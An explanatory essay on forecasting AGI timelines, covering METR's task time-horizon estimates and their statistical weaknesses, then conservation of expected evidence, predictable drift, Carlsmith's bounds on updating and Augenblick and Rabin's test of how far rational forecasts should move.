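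The main reason was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected a statistical mistake and lowered the estimate to about 12, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, gave more weight to the model's results on long tasks than to the 12-hour estimate. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four every time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

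The new reading was weak evidence about the growth *rate*. The rise from 5 hours 20 minutes (the version 1.1 figure for Opus 4.5) to 12 hours is 1.17 doublings in two and a half months. The expected increase was 0.36 doublings under the slow hypothesis and 0.63 under the fast one, so both were too low. With an error of 0.7 doublings in each reading, the likelihood ratio in favor of the fast hypothesis is only 1.2.

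But Cotra had forecast the horizon's length at the end of the year, and a higher starting point raises that figure at any growth rate. Ten more months of growth from 12 hours gives 32 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months and 68 hours if it doubles every four, both above her January median. If the true horizon was 5.3 hours, at the bottom of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 14 and 30 hours. She therefore had good reason to raise her median, but less support for 100 hours, which would require the horizon to double every 3.3 months from 12 hours.

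Cotra could have avoided much of the error in January. The footnotes to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* extrapolate from a five-hour time horizon at several rates. The doubling time in METR's original paper gives 16 hours by the end of 2026, the paper's faster rate since 2024 gives 43, and the 3.5-month doubling time of 2025 gives 54. Cotra had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20, and added a little. She concluded that extrapolating from the previous year alone would probably have worked better.

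That would have helped in this case, but one year's rate is hard to measure. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time for 2025 at around 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024. Cotra's figure for the whole of 2025 is 3.5 months, or about 107 days. Later releases and the revised tasks could both have contributed to the difference. Her forecasts of 24 and 100 hours are both above the 16 hours at which METR considers its original tasks unreliable, so those tasks can't show which forecast was closer.

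### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A shared error can bias several forecasting methods at once, but it may not affect the growth rate of a trend. If METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans were all twice as long as they should be, every time horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would still be right.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by reanalyzing the data with the human times as uncertain quantities. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long, yet estimates that this changes timelines by a year or so at most. That is consistent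 with a four-month doubling time, at which a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, takes 13 months.

Errors that depend on task length don't cancel, because newer systems get their scores from longer tasks. For example, METR's March correction lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and those of earlier systems by less, according to its note on modelling assumptions (2026). ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, and the public data can't rule this out. Stronger professionals would have finished sooner than typical ones, so the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short and the real growth faster than it looks.

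The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured how long people take on only five of them, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. Suppose those estimates are typically twice the true length, the true doubling time is seven months, and over one year the best systems move from well-measured tasks to these long ones. The horizon really doubles 1.7 times, but the error adds one more doubling, so the trend looks like a doubling every 4.4 months. Testing more AI systems on the same tasks would only reproduce the error. METR's 80% horizon isn't much of a check either, because it comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon (METR's note on the measure's limitations, 2026).

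Once a system solves nearly all the tasks, there are also few left that can distinguish a horizon of 24 hours from one of 100. The error then grows along with the gap. If the error had reached two doublings by month 24, that month's reading would provide 0.8 nats instead of 6.7, which is less than the 12-month reading in the table provides.

Even with perfect timing data, equal steps on the chart may not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A system therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. This affects only part of the chart. When they plotted estimated ability without converting it to human time, the result was almost identical to METR's trend after rescaling. But they see no reason to assume that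 the same relationship between length and difficulty will hold for tasks longer than METR's current ones.

### From a growth rate to a date

Even if everyone accepted a doubling time of four months, people would still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what horizon it requires. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Horizon that AGI requires | Wait, doubling every 4 months | Wait, doubling every 7 months |
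|---|---|---|
| One working month | 14 months | 24 months |
| One working year | 28 months | 49 months |
| 100 working years | 54 months | 95 months |

The choice of requirement matters more here than the choice between growth rates, and measuring growth can't show which requirement is right. People also revise the requirement. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of three years at 80% success, but in early 2026 he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

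Cotra suggests the requirement could be quite low. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a project of many months is usually a collection of shorter tasks. If that were true of all long projects, AI systems that reliably handled 80-hour tasks could split up work of any size among themselves. She doubts this approach will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

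*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI with people directly instead of choosing a fixed success rate, since people also fail at long tasks. It measures the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than the professionals METR hired. That length doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period, so even the growth rate depends on the measure. The faster trend suggests human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty.

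AGI may also need abilities that METR's original tasks don't test, in which case no finite horizon on those tasks would be enough. METR's November update included work that calls for judgment. When AI systems designed new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a related criticism using figures on work inside OpenAI and Google. He infers from the Epoch Capabilities Index that the METR horizon at 80% success would be 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times the 12 minutes OpenAI estimates for its real research tasks. This gap doesn't by itself contradict METR, which expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work and has found similar exponential growth in several of them. More importantly, Naam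 claims that between June and October the horizon inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly than forecast. If that continues, the METR trend is a poor guide to real research. But four months is a short time for judging a growth rate, unless OpenAI's measurements are much more precise than METR's.

Because of these disputes, strong evidence about growth can be weak evidence about AGI. Suppose the short model gives a 90% chance that horizons on METR's tasks double every four months rather than every seven. The long model gives a 60% chance, because it also allows for fast progress on checkable software tasks. Even if two years of readings made the four-month rate practically certain, the likelihood ratio between the two models would be at most 90/60, or 1.5. A ratio of 1.5 would raise the forecaster's probability for the short model from 25% to 33% and her answer to the 2030 question from 20%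 to 25%.

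## What does conservation of expected evidence forbid, and what does it allow?

Suppose a forecaster puts the 2030 question at 20% and is fairly sure that AI will set many more records next year, most of which will make her think AGI is a little nearer. Sometimes she should raise her answer now, but often her 20% already takes those records into account. She can tell which by applying conservation of expected evidence, the rule that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later.

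The proof takes two lines. Let H be the claim that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and let E be the claim that an AI system passes some test. Either E happens or it doesn't, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The left side is her probability today. The right side is the average of the two probabilities she could hold after learning the result, each weighted by her chance of ending up with it. The rule, which Yudkowsky (2007) named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, is a case of the law of total expectation. It holds for any number of possible results and over any number of steps. A rational forecaster's successive probabilities therefore form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is its present value.

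Yudkowsky's main example comes from a 1631 book by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote that the courts took a bad life as proof of guilt, and also took a good life as proof, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. If the accused fled, she was guilty, and if she stayed, the devil had held her back. Each inference might sound plausible to someone who heard only that case, but the two inferences in each pair can't both be right. If a good life raises the probability of guilt, a bad life has to lower it.

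### What a missing success costs

The rule also fixes how much a failure must lower the forecaster's answer:

fall after failure = rise after success × chance of success / chance of failure

She gives the benchmark an 87.5% chance of success overall, based on 95% under the short model and 85% under the long one. Failure is a seventh as likely as success, so it would move her estimate seven times as far, lowering it by 9 points, whereas success would raise it by 1.3.

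The table shows what she must believe after a failure if a success would take her from 20% to 22%.

| Chance of success | Answer after success | Answer after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 19.8% |
| 50% | 22% | 18% |
| 80% | 22% | 12% |
| 90% | 22% | 2% |

If she gave success a 90% chance and said it would raise her probability to 23%, she would be contradicting herself, because failure would then have to lower it below zero. This is a useful check on anyone who expects a result and also expects it to change her mind a lot.

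By contrast, when an unlikely event would raise a forecast a lot, its absence should lower the forecast only a little. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the Olympiad and thought a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI from 25% to 40%. Four contests without a gold should therefore have lowered that probability to 23.7%, a change small enough to forget to make.

It is even easier to forget when the failure isn't an event at all. Nobody issues a press release to say that no breakthrough happened in March, so silence has to count as evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance each month of an announcement that would take the forecaster from 20% to 23%. A month without one should take her down to 18.7%. If she adds three points for each announcement and subtracts nothing for quiet months, she will gain nearly 11 points in an average year, even if the year goes exactly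 as she expected. (The relevant chance is that she would have *heard* about a success. If companies would keep a breakthrough secret, silence means less.)

### Future opinions that deserve no trust

Philosophers discuss a stronger rule, the reflection principle, which covers a person's future opinions whatever causes them. Suppose the forecaster imagines that in a year she will put the 2030 question at 40%. According to the principle, on that supposition she should put it at 40% now:

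P(H, given that my later probability for H will be *r*) = *r*

Averaging over every possible value of *r* gives conservation of expected evidence again. But opinions can change for bad reasons. Van Fraassen (1995), who had proposed the reflection principle in the 1980s, wrote that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would impair his judgement. Ulysses had no reason to adopt beforehand the beliefs he would hold while listening.

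In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) treats the future self as an advisor who may have forgotten things. A forecaster who trusts that advisor's reasoning should believe what the advisor would believe if given back any evidence she has now but will later lose. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) describes van Fraassen's original reflection principle as a principle about learning, or about favorable changes of belief more generally.

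So before the forecaster moves toward the 40% she expects to reach, she should ask how she would get there. If she would get there by reading a year of company announcements and remembering only the records, the 40% is partly a product of selective memory, and she shouldn't adopt it early. If she would get there by seeing AI systems do a great deal of real work, and she is confident that they will do it, she probably should adopt it early.

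### Can a good forecaster know which way she will move?

In 2022 the forecast date for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, moved about five years earlier. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that being a slightly better Bayesian means spending your life watching others slowly make predictable updates that you made six years earlier. He said the reward is that your own beliefs can be "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect".

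Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, quoted the remark and disagreed with it. Only the average of the later probabilities has to equal today's. Frequent small moves one way can balance rare large moves the other way, so a forecaster may know which way her forecast will probably move next. The clearest cases are questions about whether an event that could happen at any time, such as the death of a head of state, will happen before a deadline. Each day without the event leaves less time for it, so a good forecaster keeps lowering her probability slightly, and occasionally the event happens and she raises it to 100%.

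Lewis argued that drift is common even without a deadline. In January 2022, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of winning re-election. A forecaster who agrees with that estimate should expect the next piece of evidence to favor Macron more often than not. If good news would take her to 63% and bad news to 54%, the rule implies that good news is twice as likely. If she then sees several pieces of good news in a row, she will be right to raise her estimate each time.

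AI benchmarks can produce a similar pattern. Suppose there are five conditionally independent benchmarks, and AI has a 95% chance of succeeding on each under the short model and an 85% chance under the long model. There is a 53% chance that AI succeeds on all five. If it does, the forecaster's answer to the 2030 question rises five times in a row, from 20% to 27%. If each move were equally likely to be up or down, the chance of five rises would be only 3%.

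Lewis is right mathematically that a walk with equal chances of a step up and a step down is only one kind of martingale. But it is a good approximation for some evidence. With the 60/40 results described earlier, the forecaster gives a favorable result a 45% chance, so her next step is almost as likely to be up as down. Lewis's kind of drift appears when one result is much more likely than the other, as with deadlines and with tests that AI usually passes.

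In the Facebook remark, Yudkowsky may have meant only that the AI results of early 2022 were foreseeable, so they shouldn't have moved the Metaculus forecast by five years. That could be true even if Lewis is right about updating in general. But probability theory can't settle whether it is true, because that depends on what people could have known about AI.

Yudkowsky has also described learning about a subject and then realizing that almost any specific fact would have moved him the same way. This is better read as discovering that his existing probability violated the 2007 rule, though *Understanding Eliezer’s “Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction”* points out that it sounds like a violation in itself. An average can't be lower than every number that goes into it, so if everything a forecaster might learn would raise her probability, the probability is too low today. The Macron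 forecaster, by contrast, can name news that would lower her forecast and knows roughly how far it would fall. A forecaster who expects her timeline to shorten can ask herself what plausible news would lengthen it. If she can't think of any, she should shorten it now.

People can also easily get too much credit for predicting that a forecast will change. Yudkowsky later claimed success for predicting that the Metaculus date would move again within three years. A critic replied with two predictions for the next three years: that the date would at some point move five years earlier (80% confidence), and that it would also at some point move five years later (85%). Both soon happened. The forecast date was June 2036 in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and March 2038 some time after that. Given enough time, a volatile forecast will move a long way in both directions, but that doesn't make its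 average change predictable.

### Sluggishness and double counting

Steady drift may be evidence of bad reasoning even if it is compatible with perfect reasoning. A commenter on Lewis's essay argued this with a made-up likelihood ratio of 2. If forecasters who react too slowly are twice as likely to show predictable drift as those who react correctly, an observer who started at even odds should, after seeing drift, put the chance that the forecaster reacts too slowly at 67%. The commenter also thought that reacting too slowly was common to begin with. A ratio of 2, or one bit of evidence, is a sensible estimate. It justifies some suspicion of a forecaster who only moves one way, but it would take many of her forecasts to establish that she reacts too slowly.

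People also have a motive to update slowly. Christiano (2018), in *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating*, imagined a forecaster called Bob who said in January that there was a 75% chance of a recession and by February believes 50%. If Bob says 50%, he admits that he may have been wrong and gives up the credit he would get if the recession came. So he says 70%, then moves gradually toward his real opinion over several months. Anyone who understands Bob can predict that his forecast will fall on average, which the rule forbids. But Christiano also showed that Bob is hard to catch, because a careful forecaster's probabilities can look just like his from outside. Suppose an event, if it is coming, would give a visible sign on any given day with a probability of 1%. If no sign appears, a careful forecaster's probability halves about every 70 days once it is small.

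*Somewhat against “just update all the way”* argues that when beliefs drift steadily in one direction, it is often a mistake to extrapolate the drift and move straight to the end, as some people recommend. Its example is someone who thinks AI will cause a catastrophe unless a researcher finds a way to prevent it, which could happen at any time. Each month without a solution makes this person slightly more worried, but the small chance of a sudden solution balances these increases, so the person has no reason to extrapolate them. A reader commented that steady drift can also come from repeatedly updating on information that isn't independent, in which case the person should partly reverse those updates.

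That possibility matters a lot for AI news. If the forecaster who wasn't sure whether benchmarks track real progress had multiplied the ratios of ten good scores, her probability on the 2030 question would have risen steadily from 20% to 49%, when the correct answer was 29%. Someone who saw it rising and told her to update all the way would have made her error worse. The same rising probability can come from a forecaster who updates too slowly and should go higher right away, one who counts evidence twice and should go lower, or a careful one who should stay put.

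The simpler view that the direction of future updates must be unpredictable is still common among people who follow AI forecasts closely. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, published in April 2026, reports that everyone in its collection who had updated since January had moved toward expecting AGI sooner. Its author treats an intuition about how people will update soon as evidence for updating now. But nearly all the 2025 updates in the same collection were toward expecting AGI later. Anyone who extrapolated from them at the end of that year would have moved in the wrong direction.

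### The chance of ever reaching 50%

A forecaster can often predict whether her probability will next rise or fall, but there is a limit to how large a change she can expect. Carlsmith (2023) writes in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that a person should never think there is more than a 1/*x* chance that her probability will grow *x*-fold. She should therefore put the chance of its ever doubling at no more than 50%, and the chance of its growing tenfold at no more than 10%.

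Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 10% probability and has a chance *q* of ever reaching 50%. If she reaches 50%, the chance that AGI arrives by 2030 is then at least even. The chance that she both reaches 50% and AGI arrives by 2030 is therefore at least half of *q*. That chance can't exceed 10%, her total probability of AGI by 2030, so *q* is at most 20%.

*q* is also at least 10%, because she will end at 100% if AGI does arrive by 2030. Where *q* falls between 10% and 20% depends on how much warning she expects. It is 10% if AGI would arrive without warning, and 20% if her probability always moves in small steps. In the second case, half the times she reaches 50% will be false alarms.

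The limits on downward moves are much looser. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 gives an 80% chance to it *not* arriving by then, which only has to grow by an eighth to reach 90%. The chance that her estimate falls to 10% at some point can therefore be as high as 89%, while the chance that it rises to 50% is at most 40%.

Someone who has gone from 10% to 50% should have given that rise at most a one in five chance beforehand. The rise is mildly surprising, but on its own it doesn't show that she made a mistake. If a dozen forecasters made the same move in the same year, it would look much worse for them, but they would mostly be reacting to the same news, so the dozen moves may be little more evidence of a mistake than one.

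The bound is most restrictive for very small probabilities. Carlsmith discussed the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. The philosopher David Thorstad had put this risk at one in five million, and later called that figure too generous. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. Some skeptics said that they would worry when the case for danger appeared in respected journals. If such a skeptic thinks there is a 10% chance of this, and that it would raise her estimate above 1%, then she should already be above 0.1%. The bound also applies to pessimists, so anyone 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

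Carlsmith warned against applying conservation of expected evidence to numbers that nobody has thought about. In his example, someone is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, then change it to one in 10⁴⁰, and are criticized for moving ten billionfold on no evidence. But they had no expectations about later estimates when they gave either number, so the change didn't violate any. Many people's stated chances of AGI by 2030 are probably less considered than they would like to admit.

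### News that is predictable but doesn't feel real

Carlsmith's main concern was a mistake he had noticed in himself. People who had expected AI to improve became much more worried when it did, as though its arrival had told them something new. In his illustration, written when GPT-4 was new, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her probability today should be

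0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But GPT-6 is far off and hard to picture, so when she imagines a scary-smart version she guesses that she would be at only 20%. That gives

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

The 24-point difference comes entirely from misjudging her own future reaction. That mistake can also cost her money. Suppose she has a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. At 20%, she will gladly agree now to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. If it does, she will think the ticket is worth $50 but have to sell it for $30.

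Carlsmith had made this kind of error in print in 2021, when he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Dividing 5% by 65% gives a 7.7% chance of catastrophe if such systems exist, so he was implying that when he saw them, he would on average be about 92% confident that things would be fine. On reflection he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. By the 1/*x* bound, he should have thought beforehand that the chance of more than doubling it was below 50%.

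The same exercise works for timelines. Suppose the forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance also thinks there is a 70% chance that by the end of 2027, AI agents will routinely finish projects that take a software team several months. She pictures this as vividly as she can and decides it would raise her estimate for AGI by 2030 to 45%. Even if she would drop to zero if it didn't happen, her estimate today has to be at least 0.7 × 45%, or 31.5%. Either the 20% is too low, the 70% is too high, or she has misjudged how she would react.

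Perhaps it is her imagined reaction that she should distrust. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows that they will think a crash much more likely once on board. They shouldn't become more worried beforehand, just as Ulysses shouldn't adopt the sirens' views. Carlsmith still tends to trust his future self about AI, who will have much more data and will see the systems up close. That seems reasonable for details that nobody can foresee. It is less convincing for a demonstration that she could have described accurately in advance, because no new fact would explain her extra fear. She may have failed to think the matter through earlier, or she may simply be impressed. Carlsmith calls it a judgement call and insists that if his future self turns out to be *less* afraid, that should count too. He recalls overhearing someone in 2018 who reasoned as Spee's courts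 did, accepting empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort.

He also thought that people should usually expect evidence to move them toward what they already believe, but he described an exception that he credits to Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their chance of dying is 8%. Most likely there will be no sign, and their chance of dying will rise to 10%, even though they will probably survive. They can predict this increase, but they couldn't predict a large one, because an event with an 80% chance can multiply a probability by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. The missing sign multiplies it by exactly that much, so it can't justify a jump to 50%.

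Someone who said 0.1% last year and now finds 20% convincing may notice that she should have thought such a change almost impossible. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and keeping the better number, since her earlier estimate may just have been wrong. The bound constrains how she should expect her present probability to change, but it is a poor reason to stay close to a past one.

### Why the date keeps receding

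AGI forecasters have long had to put up with the joke that AGI is always 20 years away. A forecaster can say that every year without making any mistake. Suppose she thinks AGI has a constant chance of arriving at any moment, with a mean wait of 20 years. There is a 95% chance that the next year passes without it. If it does, the mean wait is still 20 years, so her expected date moves one year later. There is a 5% chance that AGI arrives during the year, on average about halfway through, and then the date jumps about 19.5 years earlier. The two balance:

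0.95 × 1 year later = 0.05 × 19.5 years earlier (about 0.95 years each, before rounding)

Her date has a 61% chance of slipping by ten years over the next decade. The table shows her forecast for as long as AGI doesn't arrive.

| Start of year | Expected date | AGI by the end of 2030 | AGI within the next four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2047 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 2048 | 14% | 18% |
| 2029 | 2049 | 10% | 18% |
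| 2030 | 2050 | 5% | 18% |
| 2031 | 2051 | 0% | 18% |

Her view of AI is the same in every row. The probability of AGI by the end of 2030 falls because less time remains. The last column stays constant because it covers a different four years each time, and conservation of expected evidence applies only to a fixed question. If AGI arrived in late 2030 with no warning, she would still have been right to lower her 2030 probability for almost four years, even though doing so moved her away from the truth.

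A forecaster's expected date slips faster if she is unsure of the yearly chance. Suppose she puts 25% on a short model, with a 20% chance of AGI each year and an average wait of five years, and 75% on a long model, with a 2% chance each year and an average wait of 50. Her overall expected wait is 38.75 years. A year without AGI moves her expected date 2.6 years later. One of those years comes from the passage of time, and the other 1.6 come from her shift toward the long model.

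Other forecasters can't explain a slipping date this way. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive between the start of 2030 and the end of 2035, with every moment equally likely, has an expected date at the start of 2033. That date shouldn't change in 2027, 2028 or 2029 just because AGI hasn't arrived, since she never expected it in those years. From the start of 2030, each year without AGI should move the date back by only half a year. If her date has been moving back by a year every year since 2027, either she has learned something else that points to a later date or her stated distribution isn't the one she is using. So whether the passage of time alone can explain a slipping date depends on the forecaster's full distribution, which few people publish. Judging real forecasts also requires data on many of their changes.

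### Medians and bits can drift on average

Most published timelines are medians, which conservation of expected evidence doesn't cover. If the chance of AGI arriving is constant over time and the mean wait is 20 years, the median wait is 13.9 years. A year without AGI moves the median date one year later, while an arrival during that year moves it about 13.4 years earlier. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes move the median later by an average of 0.3 years per year. This drift in a forecaster's medians therefore doesn't show that she is irrational.

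Medians can also exaggerate very weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks AGI will arrive in either 2030 or 2060 and gives 2030 a 51% chance. Her median is 2030. The next piece of news is equally likely to take her to 53% or 49%. In the first case the median stays at 2030, and in the second it leaps to 2060, so on average she expects it to be 2045, 15 years later than it is today. Her mean date is 2044.7 before the news and, on average, 2044.7 after it. (Means have their own drawback. If someone gives any probability at all to AGI *never* arriving, her timeline has no finite mean.)

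Odds and bits can drift too. A forecaster who gives the short model a 25% probability and is about to see one of the 60/40 results would move to 33.3% after a favorable result or 18.2% after an unfavorable one.

| Measure | Before | Average after one result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the short model | 25% | 25% |
| Odds on the short model | 0.333 | 0.347 |
| Log-odds in bits | −1.58 | −1.64 |

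On average, her odds rise, her log-odds fall, and her probability stays the same. Her log-odds can therefore fall for years without any fault in her reasoning. A fair test for predictable drift should track her probability on a fixed question, such as whether AGI arrives by the end of 2030.

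## How fast should a well-calibrated forecast move?

By conservation of expected evidence, a forecaster's probability on a fixed question should neither rise nor fall on average. The same rule also determines how much it should move. If her answer to the 2030 question jumps between 20% and 60% every month and never settles, something is wrong with her reasoning, even if the rises and falls cancel. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) showed in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that the right amount of movement, on average, depends only on the probability she starts with.

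### Why movement equals the fall in uncertainty

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. Someone who goes from 20% to 30% and back has a movement of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The uncertainty of a probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. A rational forecaster's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

To prove it, take a single change from *p* to *q* and subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement. After some cancelling, this gives

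(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The forecaster knows *p* before the news arrives, so (2*p* − 1) is a fixed number. Conservation of expected evidence makes the average *q* equal to *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero. Movement and the fall in uncertainty are therefore equal on average for each change, and so for any number of changes. If she will eventually learn the answer, her uncertainty ends at zero, which means that

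expected total movement = *p*(1 − *p*)

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. The chance that both coins land heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero, and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75. The average would still be 3/16 if someone tossed both coins out of sight and revealed whether both were heads, either all at once or through a hundred small hints.

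Squaring the changes is essential because a plain sum of their sizes would have no limit, since a probability can take any number of tiny steps up and down before it settles. With squaring, a fall from 30% to zero has a movement of 0.09 if it happens at once and 0.003 if it happens in 30 one-point steps. A long slide in one direction therefore adds very little movement, much less than going back and forth does.

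### Testing real forecasts

The result lets a tester evaluate forecasters without knowing the subject or the evidence they saw. The tester collects many forecasts and divides their total movement by their total fall in uncertainty. Rational forecasters should score about 1, and a score of 1.2 means 20% too much movement. A score above 1 is, in effect, a sign that the probabilities tend to drift back toward 50%. Scores tend to be above 1 for people who overreact to news or forget what they knew before it, and below 1 for people who underreact or cling to their first opinion.

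Augenblick and Rabin applied it to three large sets of forecasts.

| Forecasts | Events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers on world politics, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, a website whose algorithm gives each baseball team's chance of winning after every play | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Prices during games on Betfair, a betting market | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved a fifth too much, and the excess seems to be a personal trait. Among volunteers who forecast more than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Random reporting errors are an unlikely explanation, since they would typically have to be 13 points when the true belief was 50%. Betfair's prices did much better, and the ratio fell to 1.01 once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. Fangraphs'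 forecasts moved slightly too little. Its algorithm looks up how often teams in similar positions won over the previous ten years, which is a poor guide if the game has changed.

### Four years at 30%

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Her expected total movement over those 48 months is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If she expects the same amount of movement every month, that is 0.21/48 = 0.0044 a month. The square root is 0.066, so her forecast should typically change by 6.6 percentage points a month. The same calculation for 209 weeks gives 3.2 points a week. The monthly figure is only about twice the weekly one because some of the weekly changes cancel.

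For a forecaster who learns about AGI at a steady rate, it is normal to say 30% in January, 37% in February and 31% in March, though many people would think her flighty for moving that much.

At the other extreme, she learns nothing until AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is the same each month, then while AGI hasn't arrived, her answer falls by about 0.5 points in the first month and about 0.7 points in the last. If AGI arrives right away, her answer jumps by 70 points. There is a 70% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in time, in which case her total movement is only about 0.002, a hundredth of the budget. In the other 30% of cases, her movement averages 0.7, so the overall average is again 0.21.

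Weather forecasts show both patterns. *Probability Paths and the Structure of Predictions over Time* (Lin, Sheng and Goel, 2021) plots forecasts for Australian cities that all gave about a 35% chance of rain a week ahead. In summer the forecasts swung up and down every day, while in winter they barely moved until just before the day itself. The budget was about 0.23 in both seasons. Someone planning a picnic would benefit from waiting for a better forecast in summer, but would gain little by waiting a day or two in winter.

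Evidence about AGI probably lies somewhere in between. The table shows how much the forecaster's answer should typically change if she expects part of its movement to come from AGI's arrival and the rest to come evenly from earlier evidence.

| Share of the budget that AGI's arrival uses | Typical change in a month | Typical change in a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Half | 4.7 points | 2.2 points |
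| 90% | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Nearly all | 0.5 points, always down | 0.1 points, always down |

So even if she expects AGI to come mostly as a surprise, she should still change her forecast by about a point a week. She should also expect the changes to grow as the deadline approaches. In the simplest version of a model by Lin and colleagues, equally important pieces of news arrive at a steady rate, and the outcome depends on whether they add up to more than some threshold. If one piece arrived each month, a forecast of 30% would typically change by 5 points in the first month and 17 in the last, because other news has less time to reverse the effect of late news.

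### Kwa and Chan on weekly updates

The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa used similar arithmetic to defend frequent changes to one's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, he imagined a probability that starts at 50% and moves one point at a time, up or down with equal chances, until it reaches 0% or 100%. On average this takes 50² = 2,500 steps. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five steps a week. Kwa expected fewer in practice, because a few big events bring much of the evidence, but he thought an ideal market's price should still move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

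Lawrence Chan, another AI safety researcher, replied with the general formula. A one-point step has a movement of 0.0001, so 2,500 of them use up the budget of 0.25. A forecast that starts at 20% takes 1,600 steps on average, and one that starts at 1% takes 99. He then explained why such averages can mislead. Half of the forecasts that start at 1% reach zero on the first step, and a few that take far more steps raise the average to 99. The number of steps also depends heavily on their size. With ten-point steps, a forecast that starts at 50% needs only 25 on average.

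Chan's main objection was that the evidence may not arrive evenly. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a catastrophe, thinks it equally likely at any time in the next ten years, and expects no warning. Her probability should fall by about a tenth of a point in a typical week. It will change by more than a point in a week only if the catastrophe comes, so the expected number of such weeks is one half.

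He was also wary of this style of argument. He recalled that Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and former options trader, had assumed that beliefs move in continuous small random steps and reached what Chan called an absurd conclusion, that the website FiveThirtyEight's election forecasts were obviously wrong, partly because they didn't stay near 50% until just before election day. A reply to Taleb, *Election predictions are arbitrage-free* (2019), describes a related rule of thumb from option pricing, that the probability should be closer to 50% and move less when the underlying quantity is more volatile. The movement result limits how far such a rule can go, because a forecast that sits at 50% until election eve still has all 0.25 of its movement to come.

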